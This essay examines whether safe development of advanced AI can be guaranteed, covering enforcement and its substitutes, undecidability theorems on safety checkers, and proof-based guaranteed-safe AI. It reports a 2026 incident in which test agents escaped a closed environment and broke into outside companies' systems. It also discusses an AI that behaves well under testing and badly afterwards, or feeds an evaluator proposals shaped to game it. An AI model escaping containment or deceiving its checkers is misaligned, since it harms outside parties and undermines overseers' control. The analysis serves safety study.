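# Can safe development of advanced AI be guaranteed, and what can replace enforcement?

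## What a guarantee would require and what enforcement does

Frontier AI models are general-purpose computer programs that a few companies train on large amounts of data, using thousands of specialised chips for months. They write software, answer questions and do research tasks, and they increasingly work as agents, which plan and carry out a series of steps with little human oversight. A *frontier developer* is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains models at or near the highest current level of capability.

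People can misuse the same abilities to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. A model may also pursue goals its makers never intended, which researchers call misalignment. Governments, companies and researchers therefore argue over whether anyone can guarantee that developers build these systems safely. Some doubt that rules will ensure this, since developers can ignore a rule that nobody can enforce. They are looking for other things that might get developers to act safely.

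AI systems now do part of the work of building AI, which leaves less time to settle how to make its development safe. *Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help, and says nobody has built one. By May 2026, the company's model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025, though people still chose most of the problems to work on.

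In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents under test had escaped a closed environment and broken into the systems of outside companies, including Hugging Face, which runs an online repository of AI technology. OpenAI called the event unprecedented (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), warned that more capable agents with the same faults might do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, perhaps within six to twelve months. He added that milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

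Amodei proposes *pacing*, which means slowing the growth of AI capability without stopping training or research. Each company would take enough time to align and safeguard its models, and outside evaluators would confirm that it had done so. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones they had, but that an extra year or two of alignment research now could greatly reduce the risk. In September 2026, the month of Amodei's essay, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also called for a slowdown (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026).

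### Three claims in one sentence

"Safe development is guaranteed" sounds like a single statement. It contains three:

- a given AI system is safe;
- every developer able to build such systems builds only safe ones;
- both of these stay true as systems change and new developers appear.

A guarantee of safe development means that every developer able to build advanced AI, at any time, builds and runs only safe systems. A single unsafe system would break the guarantee, regardless of who built it or when.

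Even if every developer permanently followed the same rule, their systems could still be unsafe, because the test the rule requires might miss dangerous behaviour. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this problem in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which examines how to check that states and companies follow rules on AI. An inspector might establish beyond doubt that a company trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computation, or that the model scored below an agreed limit on a test of risk, without establishing that the limit keeps anyone safe. Baker and colleagues regard writing rules that keep people safe as an unsolved problem.

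Even a flawless proof about one company's system would have no bearing on what a competitor builds. In *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution working paper, Steven Koonin (2026) identifies this as the main obstacle. Researchers publish the knowledge, computing power is for sale or rent, and no country has authority over everyone who might use them. A nuclear weapon requires enrichment plants or reactors and materials that inspectors can find and count, whereas anyone can copy a trained model in seconds. Koonin writes that a credit card and a cloud account will suffice for a determined actor. That may be true of quite capable models. It is much less true at the frontier, where few organisations can currently build a system because training, as Baker and colleagues describe it, is an industrial undertaking costing billions of dollars.

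The number of developers will probably grow. Baker and colleagues point out that consumer equipment may someday have the computing power of today's industrial equipment, so a guarantee would also have to cover people who are not yet developing AI. The systems also change as developers retrain them and connect them to new tools, and as customers find new uses for them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that engineers in older industries plan for such changes by maintaining the argument for a system's safety from the start of its development until its retirement. The case that an aircraft is fit to fly rests partly on the absence of crashes in testing, but also on decisions engineers made throughout its design. The paper criticizes work on frontier AI for concentrating mostly on the decision to release a model. The OpenAI agents did their damage during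 a test, so a safety argument made only at release would have come too late.

Recursive self-improvement makes lasting safety even harder. If one system designs the next, a proof about the older system applies to the newer one only if it also covers everything the older system can build. Anthropic raises the possibility that rare faults in current models will compound over generations, becoming more common and less well understood.

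Research on the models themselves mostly addresses whether a given system is safe. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue et al., 2025), which grew out of a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, calls technical solutions "necessary" but "not sufficient" for the safety of AI overall. An engineer who finds a solution cannot make a competitor use it.

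### Proof and evidence

A *guarantee* is a proof, under stated assumptions, that a harmful outcome will not occur. An engineer might prove that the program controlling a lift can never move the car while the doors are open, provided the door sensor works. *Assurance* is evidence that makes safety likely without proving it, such as a record of a million trips without an accident. An accident is possible in either case, but anyone who reads the proof knows the condition it depends on, while a record of past trips doesn't show what circumstances would cause an accident.

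A proof is also only as good as the description of safety it uses. Song and colleagues distinguish whether engineers built the system right, meaning that it meets its specification, from whether they built the right system, meaning that the specification captures what people need. If the specification for the lift omits fire, proving that the lift meets it does not show that the lift is safe in a fire.

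A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. The practice began formally in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. A safety case counts as assurance because "acceptably" means that somebody has judged the remaining risk tolerable.

A risk that is tolerable in one system can become intolerable across a whole industry. Suppose each developer has a 1 percent chance per year of building a system that causes a disaster, independently of the others. The chance that ten developers all get through ten years without a disaster is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent. Real risks are less uniform, and they are also less independent because companies copy one another's methods and may share the same faults. Still, evidence that satisfies a regulator about one product may be weak evidence about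 the safety of development as a whole.

### Checking a system and checking a promise

The word "verification" causes confusion in this debate because computer scientists and arms-control specialists use it differently. *System verification* means establishing that an AI system has a stated safety property, as when testers check whether a model refuses requests for help in making a biological weapon. *Compliance verification* means establishing that a developer or state is doing what it agreed to do, as when inspectors visit a data centre to check whether a company is running a training job it promised not to run.

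Song and colleagues use the word in the engineers' sense. Baker and colleagues use it in the arms-control sense, as does *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), which defines the verifiability of an agreement as the extent to which states can determine whether other states comply.

Making a model safe and verifying that its developer follows the rules are separate tasks, and either can succeed without the other. Inspectors may confirm that a company ran every agreed test on a model that is still dangerous. A company may also have excellent grounds for thinking its model safe but no way to show a suspicious rival what it did in training. An agreement meant to make people safer therefore needs a rule that reduces the danger and a reason for each party to believe that the others are keeping it. Baker and colleagues argue that without that belief,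 states may refuse to limit themselves at all, because restraint could leave one side weaker while the danger from the other remains.

### The parts of enforcement

*Enforcement* means detecting breaches of a rule and having an authority impose penalties large enough to matter.

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) contains all of these in some form. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing the risks of their models, comply with it, and report critical safety incidents. Detection relies on these reports and on employees, since a developer may not retaliate against covered staff who disclose information to the state's Attorney General or to a federal authority. The Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. A developer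 is also liable for departing from its own published framework, so the state can enforce promises that the company wrote itself. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

A company that cares only about money gains by breaking a rule whenever the profit from doing so exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If that chance is one half, a $1 million penalty has an expected cost of $500,000. The largest technology firms are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and equipment, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The fine for a single violation is tiny by comparison. Several violations would cost more, and the law firm Steptoe, in *California is instituting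 new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*, notes that a company could also lose goodwill among people who use AI, which it may fear more than the fine.

The Hugging Face incident has prompted enforcement action in California. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI in late September, as his office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on November 15, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to his office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Some enforcement against frontier developers is therefore possible, but the lawsuit came almost four months after OpenAI's own disclosure. Even good enforcement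 cannot guarantee safety, because a penalty imposed after the harm protects the public only if the prospect of it changes what developers do beforehand, and after a large enough catastrophe there may be no one left to fine or compensate.

A state's enforcement also stops at its border. Between states, detecting breaches and acting on them may fall to different bodies. Baker and colleagues explain that in the nuclear case, the International Atomic Energy Agency looks for breaches and refers them, chiefly through the United Nations Security Council, to states that can act. Refusing to cooperate with inspectors can itself count as a breach. If no authority were willing to act, even excellent inspection under an AI agreement would only document violations.

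### What each substitute tries to do without

A *voluntary commitment* is a public promise by a developer that no authority can compel it to keep. The developer writes the rule itself and faces no legal penalty for breaking it, and detecting a breach often depends on what the company chooses to reveal. The only pressure to comply comes from shame or the possible loss of customers and staff. President Trump, for example, called the accord that AI executives signed at the White House in September 2026 "morally binding", as Rugaber and colleagues reported.

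Reciprocity doesn't require an authority above the parties. Its basic form is the *conditional commitment*, a promise to act in a certain way if named others do the same. Anthropic has come close to making one, writing that it expects it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. The penalty for cheating is that the others stop holding back. If each party would rather keep the bargain than face that penalty, the result is a *self-enforcing agreement*. Detection matters as much here as under any law, because the parties can't respond to a breach they haven't noticed.

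Self-interest could replace enforcement if unsafe products lose developers money, because developers would then avoid them without rules or inspectors. Song and colleagues compare AI companies with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but collaborate on safety information, and they argue that no company or country gains from AI incidents. The argument from self-interest is strongest when a developer bears the losses from its own failures, and weaker when strangers bear them or when caution means losing a race. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in mid-2026 asking for an international framework to slow development. The signatories argued that competitive pressure prevents any one company from slowing alone.

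A *commitment device* is an arrangement that penalizes breaking a promise or makes breaking it impossible. For example, a company might deposit a large sum with a third party and forfeit the money if it breaks the promise. The aim is to avoid depending on an authority's willingness to punish a breach after it happens, by having the developer set the penalty in advance, while it still wants to be believed. Unless the device makes a breach physically impossible, someone must still be able to tell whether one has occurred.

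Amodei's proposal for *embedded evaluators* addresses that need for detection. These are outside assessors who work inside a developer with access like an employee's; ABC News mentions offices, access badges and company laptops. Amodei has committed Anthropic to the arrangement without waiting for competitors, and cites the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks as a precedent. Those supervisors, however, have a regulator's authority. A company that invites evaluators in voluntarily can also ask them to leave, unless a contract or a law prevents it.

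## Theorems against certifying every AI system as safe

An evaluator with full access to a developer's systems still needs a way to tell which of them are safe. The ideal tool would be a universal safety checker, a procedure that reads the code of any AI system, always finishes, and always answers correctly whether the system is safe. A law could then require every developer to use it. Such a checker is impossible, and the proof rests on mathematics from the 1930s that applies to all computer programs. This result is much narrower than the conclusion some scientists and press offices have drawn, that nobody could control a very intelligent machine.

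### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A program that counts up from 1 and stops at 100 will finish, but one that stops only when it reaches a negative number will run forever. The *halting problem* is to determine whether a given program will finish on a given input. In 1936, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that no single method can do this correctly for every program and input. A yes-or-no problem is *undecidable* when no program can answer every case of it correctly in a finite time.

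To see why, suppose a program called Predictor solves the halting problem. A programmer could use it to write a second program, Contrary, which takes a program's code and runs Predictor to check whether that program would halt if it received its own code as input. Contrary then loops forever if Predictor outputs "halts" and stops if Predictor outputs "runs forever". When Contrary receives its own code, it does the opposite of what Predictor outputs about it. Predictor is therefore wrong in either case, so it can't exist.

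Running a program can confirm that it halts, but not that it will run forever, because a program that has run for a million steps might still stop at the next one.

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost every question about what programs do. Under *Rice's theorem*, no general method can decide which programs have a given behavioural property, unless all programs have it or none do. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) lists some simple-sounding examples, such as whether a program accepts exactly one password. The theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it is under 100 lines long, which anyone can check. But it does apply to safety, because safety is a property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

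### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues also prove the result about safety directly, by showing that a universal safety checker would solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose a checker exists that takes any program and input, always finishes, and correctly answers whether running the program would harm people.
2. Choose any program T and input I for which you would like to solve the halting problem.
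3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which runs T on I in isolation, so that T can't affect the outside world. If T finishes, HaltHarm then carries out some harmful action.
4. If T halts, HaltHarm does harm. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never reaches the harmful step and is harmless.
5. Give HaltHarm to the checker. The answer "harmful" means that T halts, and the answer "harmless" means that it doesn't.
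6. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem for every program and input. Since nothing can do that, the checker can't exist.

Nobody has to run HaltHarm for the argument to work, because the checker only needs to read its code.

Even a short, clear program can be impossible to certify with current methods. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives an example based on Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The program checks these numbers in order and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Certifying the program as safe would require proving the conjecture. Mathematicians have found no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, but the conjecture was still unproved when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026.

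### Containing a superintelligence

A superintelligence is a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than the most gifted people. Alfonseca and colleagues consider a containment algorithm that would let such an agent act when its actions were harmless and stop it otherwise. They assume that the agent can simulate any program, can receive any program and data as part of its input (the state of the world), and can take at least one harmful action. They conclude that no algorithm can contain such an agent in every case.

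These assumptions are stronger than they look. The ability to run any program doesn't by itself make a machine dangerous or unpredictable. Alfonseca and colleagues' own proof treats any program T as harmless because HaltHarm runs it in isolation. The contradiction arises only because HaltHarm then takes a harmful action that depends on whether T halts. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), makes a related objection. It argues that engineers could build an AI that doesn't execute arbitrary subroutines, since the problems people want it to solve aren't arbitrary. Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated a similar objection, arguing that a machine able to help with epidemics or climate change can't work within the restrictions that make programs easy to verify. They may be right, but this is a judgement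 about what useful AI requires, and Turing's and Rice's theorems don't settle it.

CSER's main objection is that safety engineers work with particular programs. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Similarly, we can tell that a program is harmless if all it does is print "I am not dangerous" and stop, without needing a checker that works on every program. Engineers have also proved properties of much larger software, including an operating system.

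Alfonseca and colleagues accept part of this. They note in their published paper that the halting problem doesn't make every program unpredictable, and that approximate methods might reduce the practical problem to an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". Neither remark appears in a 2016 preprint of the paper. The preprint also called containment impossible, which the published abstract narrows to "total containment". A tiny error rate could be an excellent result for someone who wants assurance, but any rate above zero rules out a guarantee for all programs.

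The publicity left out these qualifications. According to the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, the calculations showed that controlling a superintelligent AI would be "fundamentally impossible". IMDEA Networks' *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* likewise reported that it "would not be possible". The proof shows only that no algorithm can correctly judge every case. People control many things without such an algorithm, for example by limiting what a machine can reach or by refusing to run anything they don't understand.

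The theorem also can't show that superintelligence is especially dangerous, because it applies equally to the programs on a phone. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that people use their phones every day without proof that an app won't start a nuclear war. Alfonseca told Yuan (2021) that if artificial general intelligence never arrives, the theorem will be "just a theoretical exercise". Any greater danger from a superintelligence would come from what it can do and the difficulty of understanding it.

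*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) also infers unpredictability too quickly from undecidability. It uses the theorems of Turing and Gödel to argue that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably, but a model could raise undecidable questions and still be entirely predictable in the respect that matters. For instance, we don't need to solve the halting problem to know that a model with no connection to a missile launcher won't fire one directly.

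In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, Yampolskiy (2016) uses the term *unverifiability* for limits of this kind in mathematical proofs, software and AI. He proposes studying verifiers, including people, programs, communities and superintelligences, and asks how any of them could verify its own reliability. If a second verifier has to check the first, someone must check the second. This is a real problem, but it doesn't make all verification worthless. Mathematicians already trust proof-checking programs small enough for people to inspect by hand, and these programs can check proofs that no person could have found.

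### What a gatekeeper can and cannot certify

AI agents now write and run a great deal of code, so the question of whether to run an unfamiliar program comes up constantly. Pérez-Acle imagines an AI assistant that submits small programs to a gatekeeper, which must decide from the code whether each may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for identifying permitted programs and another for forbidden ones. Pérez-Acle asks whether both rulebooks can be complete, and makes three assumptions:

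- the programming language can express any computation, with no fixed limit on time or memory;
- the rules concern only what an observer can see a program do;
- a machine can check the evidence for every verdict in a finite time.

Under these assumptions, Pérez-Acle proves that no pair of rulebooks can be complete for any of three simple rules.

| Rule | Can evidence confirm every breach? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
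|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whichever of two secrets the program receives | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

A gatekeeper can confirm that a program performs a forbidden action by running it until it does, but can't confirm by running it that it never will. The other two rules are harder to check because running a program can't always confirm even a violation. A program that hasn't answered a request may only be slow, and one that has answered a thousand requests may still ignore the next. Two runs with different secrets may diverge even if they have published the same output so far. If one run has fallen silent, an observer can't tell whether it has stopped or will catch up with the other.

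Longer rulebooks certify more programs but always leave out some safe ones. Pérez-Acle constructs a program that searches the rulebook for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. If the rulebook certified this program, it would be certifying an unsafe program. A reliable rulebook therefore never certifies it, so the program searches forever, does nothing forbidden, and is safe. The program is only slightly longer than the rulebook. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) reaches a similar result by measuring how much information it takes to describe an interaction with an AI system. Once interactions that comply with a policy are complex enough, no fixed formal verifier can certify all of them.

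These results don't rule out checking a program on a real computer, which has limited time and memory. If the program may run for at most an hour, the gatekeeper can run it for an hour in a sandbox (a closed environment where it can do no damage) and see what happens. But Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this in the worst case. A program can be written to run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts, so a checker that finishes well before the hour is up will be wrong about that program. Without a time limit, checking can take far longer, because a machine with m bits of memory can be in 2ᵐ different states and a checker may have to work through a large share of them.

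Programs this hard to check seem to be rare unless someone writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions and found that about 1.6 percent were unsafe. Watching each program for only eight steps missed 30.2 percent of the unsafe ones with 24 instructions, while watching for 128 steps missed none. The experiment shows that an undecidable problem can be easy in nearly all the cases a particular source produces, although random programs this short are a poor guide to software written by an AI agent.

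A gatekeeper can also avoid the problem by approving only programs it can prove safe. Operating systems already do this with the eBPF verifier, which checks small programs before they run inside the core of the system and rejects any it can't prove safe, including some that are harmless. Pérez-Acle's theorems don't rule out a gatekeeper of this kind that is right about every program it approves. They also don't rule out limiting a program's running time, or monitoring the program as it runs and blocking the forbidden action when the program attempts it.

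This weakens the sceptical argument considerably, because a guarantee of safety requires only that no unsafe program gets through, not that every program is judged correctly. A gatekeeper that refused every program would meet that standard but be useless, so the practical question is how many useful programs it must refuse. Pérez-Acle's theorems don't settle this, since they show only that the number is infinite. The forbidden action in these proofs is also a single, precisely defined operation, and nobody has defined harm to people as precisely.

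### Building systems that can be checked

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept Rice's theorem and propose a way to work around it. They would start with a small set of components that have the desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it, instead of training an arbitrary model and then trying to prove it safe. Every system built this way also has the property, and there are infinitely many such systems.

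A 2024 preprint of *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* gives a simple example. Suppose a model looks at an image and outputs the probability that it shows a cat. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, but an ordinary neural network might output 1.7. Adding a final step that keeps the output between 0 and 1 makes this impossible, whatever the network has learned and whatever image it receives, and this can be proved without testing any images.

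Melo and colleagues also want every system to halt. A neural network with a fixed number of layers always halts because it performs a fixed amount of computation. A language model produces text piece by piece until it generates an end marker, which might never happen, so developers cap the length of its output. Even with this cap, an agent that calls the model repeatedly might never halt. Melo and colleagues would ensure that it does by making the agent reach a final state after a limited number of steps, for instance with a counter that the agent can't reset.

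If a system always halts, someone can in principle test it on every input, but there are 2ᴸ inputs of L bits. Ten characters of ordinary text, at eight bits each, give 2⁸⁰ possibilities, or about 10²⁴, and a machine testing a billion of them every second would need about 38 million years. Melo and colleagues accept that exhaustive testing is impractical and suggest a filter. A second program, which they call a judge, examines each output before it leaves the system, and the system replaces any output the judge rejects with a harmless one.

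The filter slows the system because the judge runs every time, and the substitutes make the system less useful. Forcing an agent to stop after a set time limits the tasks it can do. The hardest part is writing a judge that expresses what people mean by an acceptable output. Melo and colleagues say that halting makes it possible to decide whether a system is aligned but doesn't make it aligned. With a malicious judge, the same construction would guarantee that the system always misbehaved.

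When an AI agent outputs a program, the judge must decide whether that program is safe to run, and no general method can do this for every program. Like Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper, a judge that always halts and never approves a harmful program must reject some harmless ones. An agent can also do harm through a series of actions that each look acceptable, so judging them one by one isn't enough.

### Systems that change themselves

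Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that Melo and colleagues have only moved the problem. The paper defines an artificial general intelligence as a system that can carry out any computation and can modify itself without restriction. It then argues that no method of verifying such systems can have all three of the following properties:

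- it is infallible, meaning that it never certifies an unsafe system;
- it is complete, meaning that it certifies every safe one;
- it is tractable, meaning that the work grows manageably with the size of the problem.

Gumbau Mezquita concedes that exhaustive search can settle whether one fixed, finite system is safe, but the search may be too large to carry out. Chess, for example, has simple rules but around 10⁴⁴ positions, too many for any computer to search completely. Gumbau Mezquita argues that checking the hardest safety properties takes this kind of effort even for a fixed system, assuming a standard conjecture about the limits of fast computation (that P differs from PSPACE). No algorithm can check in general whether a property holds across all possible finite systems, as the Soviet mathematician Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. According to Gumbau Mezquita, a developer needs such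 a universal result because a system that modifies itself might turn into any finite system.

The paper's theorem on self-modification concerns a fixed rule that turns each program into its successor. The theorem assumes that programs with the same behaviour have successors with the same behaviour, and that the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. It also assumes that a program that never answers is unsafe and has an unsafe successor. Under these assumptions, no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the next modification will change its safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem again, because keeping the same safety status when modified is a property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

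From this, Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. The theorem doesn't support a conclusion that strong. It rules out a method that works for every starting program, but a particular system might change in ways that someone can prove harmless. A developer could also let the system adopt a new version only if it came with a proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that the theorem may not apply to a system whose permitted changes are restricted, though the restrictions make the system less able to improve.

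Gumbau Mezquita also argues that having one AI supervise another can't help, because any supervisor able to understand a general AI must itself be a general AI and will need its own supervisor. This is true if the supervisor has to work out for itself whether the system is safe, but not if the system has to supply a proof, since a simple program can check each step of a proof it could never have found. Computer scientists call this arrangement proof-carrying code, and Gumbau Mezquita describes the checking as fast. The drawback of this arrangement is that the AI can't take a safe action unless it can prove the action is safe.

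*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) bears more directly on recursive self-improvement. It considers a gate that accepts changes to an AI system if they are improvements and rejects them otherwise. No program can do this correctly for every proposed change, which the paper describes as close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. The paper then considers an easier task, in which a searcher has to find only one improvement among the proposals and may read the code of the program that generates them. This is still impossible in general, because the generator can contain a copy of the searcher and produce proposals whose quality depends on what the searcher will choose.

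A developer that uses AI to design its next model may face a generator like this, because the AI system writing the proposals may have a lot of information about how the developer evaluates them. The developer can protect itself by keeping the current version whenever it can't prove that a change is safe, but it will then miss some real improvements that a competitor with lower standards may adopt.

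### Slow checks and rare safe systems

Some researchers have tried to show that verification is infeasible even for finite systems that always halt. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reports a result by Agarwal on simple neural networks, in which information passes once from input to output. Deciding whether such a network satisfies a given alignment property on all inputs is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case. Some restricted systems and properties may still be easy to verify, according to the paper.

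Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, proves a similar result by considering an AI system that receives true or false values for the m variables of a logical formula. The system behaves safely if those values make the formula true and unsafely if they make it false, so it is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all 2ᵐ combinations. Checking this is *coNP-complete*. One counterexample proves that the system is not perfectly safe, but no known method can always confirm quickly that it is. The result assumes that the AI system is flexible enough to represent any such formula, which is plausible for modern neural networks.

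Yao then claims that the difficulty remains when people will tolerate a small rate of failure, such as one in a billion. The proof doesn't support this for large systems. If the formula isn't always true, it may fail for just one combination out of 2ᵐ, so the proof applies only to tolerances below 1 in 2ᵐ. With 30 variables, that limit is slightly below one in a billion, and each added variable halves it. For larger systems, random sampling can provide evidence that the failure rate is within a tolerance of one in a billion. If a system passes about three billion randomly chosen tests without a failure, a tester can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate on such inputs is below one in a billion. This assurance holds only if the inputs people actually use resemble the tests, and an attacker looking for the one input that makes the system fail won't choose at random.

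*The Alignment Trap* also claims that safe systems have *measure zero*. A neural network's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and each possible setting of them can be treated as a point in a space. A set of points has measure zero if it takes up no volume in that space, as a line takes up no area on a page. Yao argues that the settings that make a common type of network robustly safe form such a set, and that training will therefore almost never find one.

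The proof has a serious flaw. Yao defines a safety margin, calls a network safe if its margin is at least some minimum, and states that the margin changes continuously with the network's parameters. Any network whose margin is above the minimum therefore stays safe under small enough parameter changes, so it is surrounded by a region of safe networks that has volume. This contradicts Yao's claim that an arbitrarily small change can always push the margin below the minimum. In the paper's experiment with 50,000 randomly chosen, very simple systems, 0.372 percent had a hazard probability below 1 percent. Safe systems were rare by that standard, but if they had measure zero, the sample would almost certainly have contained none.

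Even a correct measure-zero theorem might say little about systems that people design. The formula wx + b, where w and b are parameters and x can be any number, stays between 0 and 1 for every x only if w is exactly zero, so the acceptable settings have measure zero. If we add the final step from Melo and colleagues' cat example, which cuts off anything outside the range, every setting of w and b becomes acceptable. Whether a property has measure zero or holds everywhere can therefore depend on the design, which engineers choose. Training also doesn't pick settings at random, so it can reach a set of measure zero, just as a marble dropped into a bowl settles at the lowest point even though that point has no area.

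In a second paper, *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (2025), Yao claims that any useful universal approximator must fail catastrophically. The argument starts from the claims that almost all smooth functions are dangerously unstable and that a sufficiently large neural network can approximate any of them. But a network's ability to represent a dangerous function doesn't mean that it computes one after training, and the function a developer selects may be one of the exceptions. Yao's corollary that any AI able to solve the alignment problem must itself be unaligned depends on the same mistake.

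Yao's defence of worst-case reasoning is more persuasive. Programmers usually ignore rare bad cases because ordinary users seldom run into them. A capable AI pursuing the wrong goal might look for them, and might behave well during tests and badly afterwards. Pérez-Acle's experiments support this concern. Random programs were easy to check, but a program written against a particular checker defeated it every time, unless the checker ran the program for the full time allowed. Developers therefore can't assume that verification will be easy just because it is easy on average. Even against an adversary, they can refuse to run whatever they can't prove safe, though how much they would have to give up depends on how many useful systems come with proofs.

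## Proofs about particular systems

The theorems of Turing and Rice do not rule out proving that a particular program is safe, and engineers have done this with ordinary software for decades. *Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property, usually with a proof checker that confirms every step. Some researchers want to extend this method from ordinary software to the behavior of AI systems. Most of the difficulty is in describing the world outside the computer mathematically, which such proofs require.

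### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named this programme and set out its general form in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that testing can't justify enough confidence in a dangerous system, because an adversary may find a failure that the testers missed. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. They want AI to become safer in the way bridges did. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but engineers with a better theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4 percent per decade.

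A guaranteed safe system has three parts besides the AI itself:

- The *world model* takes in a state of the world and an action the AI might take, and puts out a prediction of what would follow. The prediction can be a range of outcomes or a set of probabilities.
- The *safety specification* takes in predicted outcomes and sorts them into acceptable and unacceptable, or limits how probable the unacceptable ones may be.
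- The *verifier* takes in the world model, the specification and the AI system (or just one of its outputs). It puts out a proof that the AI meets the specification in that world model or, failing that, an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

Suppose an AI controls the valve that fills a water tank 10 metres high. In the world model, an open valve raises the water by at most 0.2 metres a minute, a closed valve lets nothing in, and the sensor is wrong by at most 0.1 metres. The specification is that the tank never overflows. Once a minute, a simple safety program reads the sensor and lets the AI open the valve only if the reading is below 9.5 metres. The true level is then below 9.6 metres, so it can't pass 9.8 metres before the next reading. If the tank starts below 9.8 metres, it never overflows.

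This proof works even if nobody understands how the AI decides when to open the valve. Dalrymple and colleagues consider this a strength of the approach because it lets developers keep using neural networks that are hard to understand. But the tank can still overflow if rain gets in, because the world model doesn't include rain.

Engineers can write a world model by hand when they know the environment well, as they do for aircraft controllers. For anything as complicated as an economy, Dalrymple and colleagues expect that an AI will have to learn the model from data or write it as a program. They rank possible models by how much safety each would provide, with a trained simulator that nobody can interpret near the bottom, a model that human experts have fully audited higher, and a model proved to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics higher still.

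A guarantee should also allow for errors in the world model. Suppose a verifier proves that a plan of n steps is safe, and the model's chance of being wrong at each step is at most ε. The probability that the plan is safe in the real world is then at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, this bound is about 90 percent for 100 steps but under 1 percent for 5,000, so a guarantee for an agent that works for months needs an extremely accurate model. A proof inside the model can't show how often the model is wrong, so ε has to be estimated from observation, and the guarantee depends on that estimate.

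### Systems that carry their own proofs

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose something more ambitious. They start from proof-carrying code, with AI writing both the program and the proof, and extend the idea to artificial general intelligence and to *provably compliant hardware*. This hardware consists of chips and other devices that provably obey stated rules, such as a rule against running code that lacks a valid proof. They reason that "no matter how superintelligent an AI is, it can't do what's provably impossible".

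They imagine a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, pays a laboratory to make it and releases it from drones. In their scheme, the design software would produce only designs that were provably safe for humans, the chips in data centres would run only certified programs, and the DNA synthesis machines and drones would need proofs of safety before they operated. The group would have to get past all of these barriers.

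The AI that writes the proofs does not need to be trustworthy or even competent. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that a language model writing proofs can produce any amount of nonsense without doing harm, because the proof checker rejects invalid proofs and the model has to try again. This division of labour has worked very well for software.

### What AI has proved about software

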